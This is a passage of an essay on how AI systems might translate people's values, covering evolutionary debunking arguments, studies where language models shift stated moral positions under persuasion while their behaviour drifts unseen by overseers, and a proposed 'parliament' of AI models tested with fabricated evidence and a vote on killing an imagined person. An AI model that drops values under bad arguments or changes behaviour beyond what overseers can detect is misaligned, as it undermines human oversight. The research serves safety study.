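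The person wants there to be no genocide, not just no sign of one. But according to the essay, serving the thing itself is difficult for someone like the shopkeeper. An AI that adopts his model will make bad predictions, because it will expect spirits to do things. If it uses its own, better model, that model won't contain the thing he cared about.

Watching what he does won't settle the matter. The essay notes that people care about strangers they will never affect, and no choice of theirs reveals this. The bloodline case has the same problem. Most parents raise their own genetic children, an option that scores fairly well on nearly every row of the table except fitness. An AI that had observed a million such families would have little evidence about whether the parents cared about belonging, descent or company. It would have to ask, or look for unusual cases, such as families who adopt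 or whose babies were switched at the hospital.

### Debunking arguments as a hazard for AI systems

An AI with knowledge of evolutionary biology can also assess whether a value is worth keeping. Dale and Saad sort what developers might align an AI with into psychological, procedural and normative targets. Psychological targets are facts about minds, such as what people prefer or would prefer with full information. Procedural targets are the results of a procedure, such as a referendum. Normative targets use moral terms, either directly, as in "act with compassion", or indirectly, as in "do whatever the true moral theory recommends".

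Debunking arguments bear on all of these targets, so developers can't avoid them by choosing a different kind. If people want an AI to take such arguments into account, an AI that serves their preferences has to do so. If the target is a procedure, an argument might show that some voters' preferences come from a debunked belief about outsiders and shouldn't count, or that the rule for excluding somebody from the vote was a product of bias. If the target is normative, an argument can remove a value from the list. It can also add values, since someone who becomes less sure of their favourite view may have to take seriously others they had dismissed.

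Dale and Saad add that the right target may depend on what a system can affect. It may be fine for a personal assistant to simply follow its owner's preferences if it can affect only the owner. That would cover Martin and Paul, each with his own assistant, but not a system that wrote a country's adoption law.

#### Ignoring the arguments, accepting them all, or accepting some

Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep a very capable AI from ever responding to debunking arguments. The premises of these arguments are scattered through biology and philosophy, and removing them all would damage the system's understanding of other things. The system might also notice the gap, infer that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good, and change its values for that reason.

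Training the AI system to accept every debunking argument would be worse. Selection helped shape almost everything people value, so the system would quickly abandon values its developers wanted it to keep.

The remaining option is to train the system to accept some arguments and reject others, but it may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Dale and Saad imagine a system that correctly learns to discount prejudice in favour of one's own group, then notices that concern for friends and family has similar tribal roots and discards that too. If such a system translated the wish for a bloodline, it might tell the man to give his time to strangers' children and regard his own attachment as an error.

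It could avoid this by comparing how the two attitudes respond to the facts, such as a child's needs. But a system trained on a list of approved and rejected arguments might never learn to make that comparison, because "it evolved in small groups" would predict many of the right answers.

Evolutionary reasoning can also lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. Dearnaley argues in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* that moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, so extending it to machines people built is a category error. Dale and Saad suggest that if people excluded digital minds from moral concern only because our ancestors never had a chance to cooperate with any, that origin might be a reason to doubt the exclusion. An AI asked to choose between these arguments would be judging its own moral standing.

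Because the arguments are so hard to judge, Dale and Saad think it better for an AI to change its values too little than too much. Accepting a bad debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, whereas a dangerous system wouldn't become safe by accepting a sound one. They would like an AI to ask a human overseer before it acts on such an argument when the stakes are high. This seems right for a powerful system, though caution can also harm people. A cautious AI advising the official in Toledo would have kept excluding the families until somebody corrected it.

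### How easily language models change their stated values

Dale and Saad wrote in 2024 about what AI systems might do, and researchers have since measured how often argument shifts the stated positions of existing ones. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired models that disagreed about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests. Over ten rounds, either the models debated each other or one tried to persuade the other. GPT-5 shifted its stated position 54.7 per cent of the time after a debate and 72.7 per cent after persuasion, compared with 24.9 and 27.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

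The researchers also tested the models' behaviour, for example by giving them a task and seeing which tool they chose. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour in 40 per cent of cases, considerably more often than it changed its stated position. Stated positions tended to change early in a conversation, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. An overseer who only asks a system about its values could therefore miss part of the change.

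Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be steadier. A change of position isn't necessarily a fault, since models disagreed on the topics and some of the arguments may have been good. The important question for translation is whether a model changes its position for good reasons.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented an argument for a different position. The models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards that position when it was one or two points away, but only 7 to 24 per cent when it was four or more points away. This pattern didn't carry over to a small set of factual questions. The models were also more open to a view if the researchers presented it as the model's own earlier answer.

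This is worrying for anyone tracing a chain of purposes, because each link is close to the one before. A model might refuse outright to tell the man that he should want copies of his genes, yet agree, one step at a time, that blood was for belonging, belonging was for support, support was for surviving offspring, and surviving offspring were for copying genes. Wang and Koch didn't test a series like this, so this is a guess, but a developer could easily test it by comparing a model's answer after all four steps with its answer to the last step alone.

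Models' judgments also seem less stable in difficult cases than in easy ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models judging who was at fault in people's accounts of their own conflicts. Adding persuasive touches to an account, such as self-blame or a claim that others agreed, reversed between 10.0 and 12.1 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. Across all the changes to the accounts, verdicts that spread the blame flipped 2.7 times as often as those that concentrated it. A lost value with several reasonable replacements is probably more like a case where the blame is spread.

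#### Better arguments without better judgment

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to make a small model from Google's Gemma family steadier by training it to argue well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma, judged which were better, and learned from its own judgments.

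The model became more decisive after training. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3 per cent. But it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often, 44.0 per cent of the time compared with 45.3 per cent before. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

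This was one small model, and a larger one might have learned something better from the same training. But the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on consistency. If an AI translates the man's wish the same way however he orders the options, it may just be accepting his own description each time, for example if he opened the conversation by calling the wish "really about genetics".

### A parliament of AIs

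Dale and Saad propose giving power to a group of AIs instead of a single one. The members would have different outlooks, and the group could act only with a high level of agreement. An argument that misleads a utilitarian member may not mislead one who believes in strict duties. So a bad debunking argument should usually leave the group deadlocked, which its overseers can correct more easily than a catastrophe.

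For example, they suggest making a parliament from three copies of GPT-4, a 2023 model. One copy would be trained to respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would show them fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If even one member votes no, the killing does not go ahead and the parliament passes the test.

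The safety of this arrangement depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each member falls for a bad argument one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three fall for it one time in 1,000. But if half of each member's mistakes come from a weakness that makes all three fail together, they all fall for it at least one time in 20, which is only twice as good as having a single member.

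Copies of one model with different instructions may well share weaknesses. The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained argued from five ethical frameworks in turn, including Kant's and utilitarianism. Training changed its style in similar ways under all five, and it used less Kantian vocabulary afterward even when arguing as a Kantian. Style isn't the same as judgment, but this suggests that assigning different philosophies to copies of a model may not make their judgments independent. Building the parliament from different companies' models would help, as long as they hadn't been trained on much the same text.

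Dale and Saad recognize that members could influence one another. Debate before voting makes the reasoning easier for overseers to follow, but it may also lead to groupthink, secret deals or deference to one dominant member. Wang and Koch tested this kind of influence by putting one copy of a model in a discussion with three other copies, whose positions the researchers had assigned. The more capable models tended to hold out against a majority but give way when all three opposed them. So a lone dissenter, on whom the safety of the parliament may depend, is in the position where these models are most likely to give way. Having members vote before they talk would protect the dissenter, and Dale and Saad suggest a version with two chambers, one that debates and one that votes independently.

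Requiring agreement also blocks some good decisions. If each member independently approves a good proposal nine times in ten, three members will all approve it 73 per cent of the time, and ten members only 35 per cent. Dale and Saad would accept a lower threshold if tests showed it to be safe. They acknowledge that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, as on a motorway. They also acknowledge that several AIs cost more to run than one, though running models costs little compared with training them. Nobody yet knows whether the method would work for problems other than debunking arguments.

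Deadlock is a further problem when translating values. The proposal relies on the existing arrangement being tolerable in the meantime, but the person has come for help because the old value has lost its object. If the parliament can't agree on what should replace the family's blood, the man is left where he started, and he can't wait indefinitely if he wants to raise a child. Disagreement would still be useful to him, though, because if a utilitarian member and a common-sense member propose different replacements, the parliament could show him both.

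### When to give the person several candidates

Often an AI should just pick. If a woman asks it to order a taxi and there are none, it can suggest the bus, and she won't want an essay on what taxis were for. It should offer several translations when the choice matters and any of these conditions holds:

- Plausible stopping rules rank the options differently, as they do for adoption.
- What the AI knows about the person fits more than one end. A man who has raised his own child could have been pursuing most of the ends in the table.
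- The AI's own answer changes when it starts afresh with the arguments in another order, or when it leaves out the person's description of the problem.
- The result would be hard to undo, or would fall on someone else, such as a child.

How the AI presents the choice also matters. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to pose as a neutral ethics coach while trying to shift people's ratings of an immoral act in a chosen direction. An honest assistant wouldn't have such instructions, but people may trust its apparent neutrality just as much, and it could lean towards one candidate without anyone intending it to.

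The assistant should describe what each candidate would keep and lose, in similar detail. Before it offers an opinion, it can ask about concrete cases, such as whether an adopted child or an unknown biological child would continue the family. It should label evolutionary claims as explanations and say when there is little evidence for them. The person should be able to answer "none of these" and to see the list again another day in a different order.

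A short list of what the value might have been for is better than a complete one. For the man who mourned his family's bloodline, the assistant might list belonging, descent and companionship, and explain that adoption would provide belonging and companionship but not descent. If he can't decide and is still young, it could suggest freezing a sperm sample, which costs little and keeps all three possible. If his partner is forty-two and they want a genetic child, it should tell them that waiting lowers their chance of having one.
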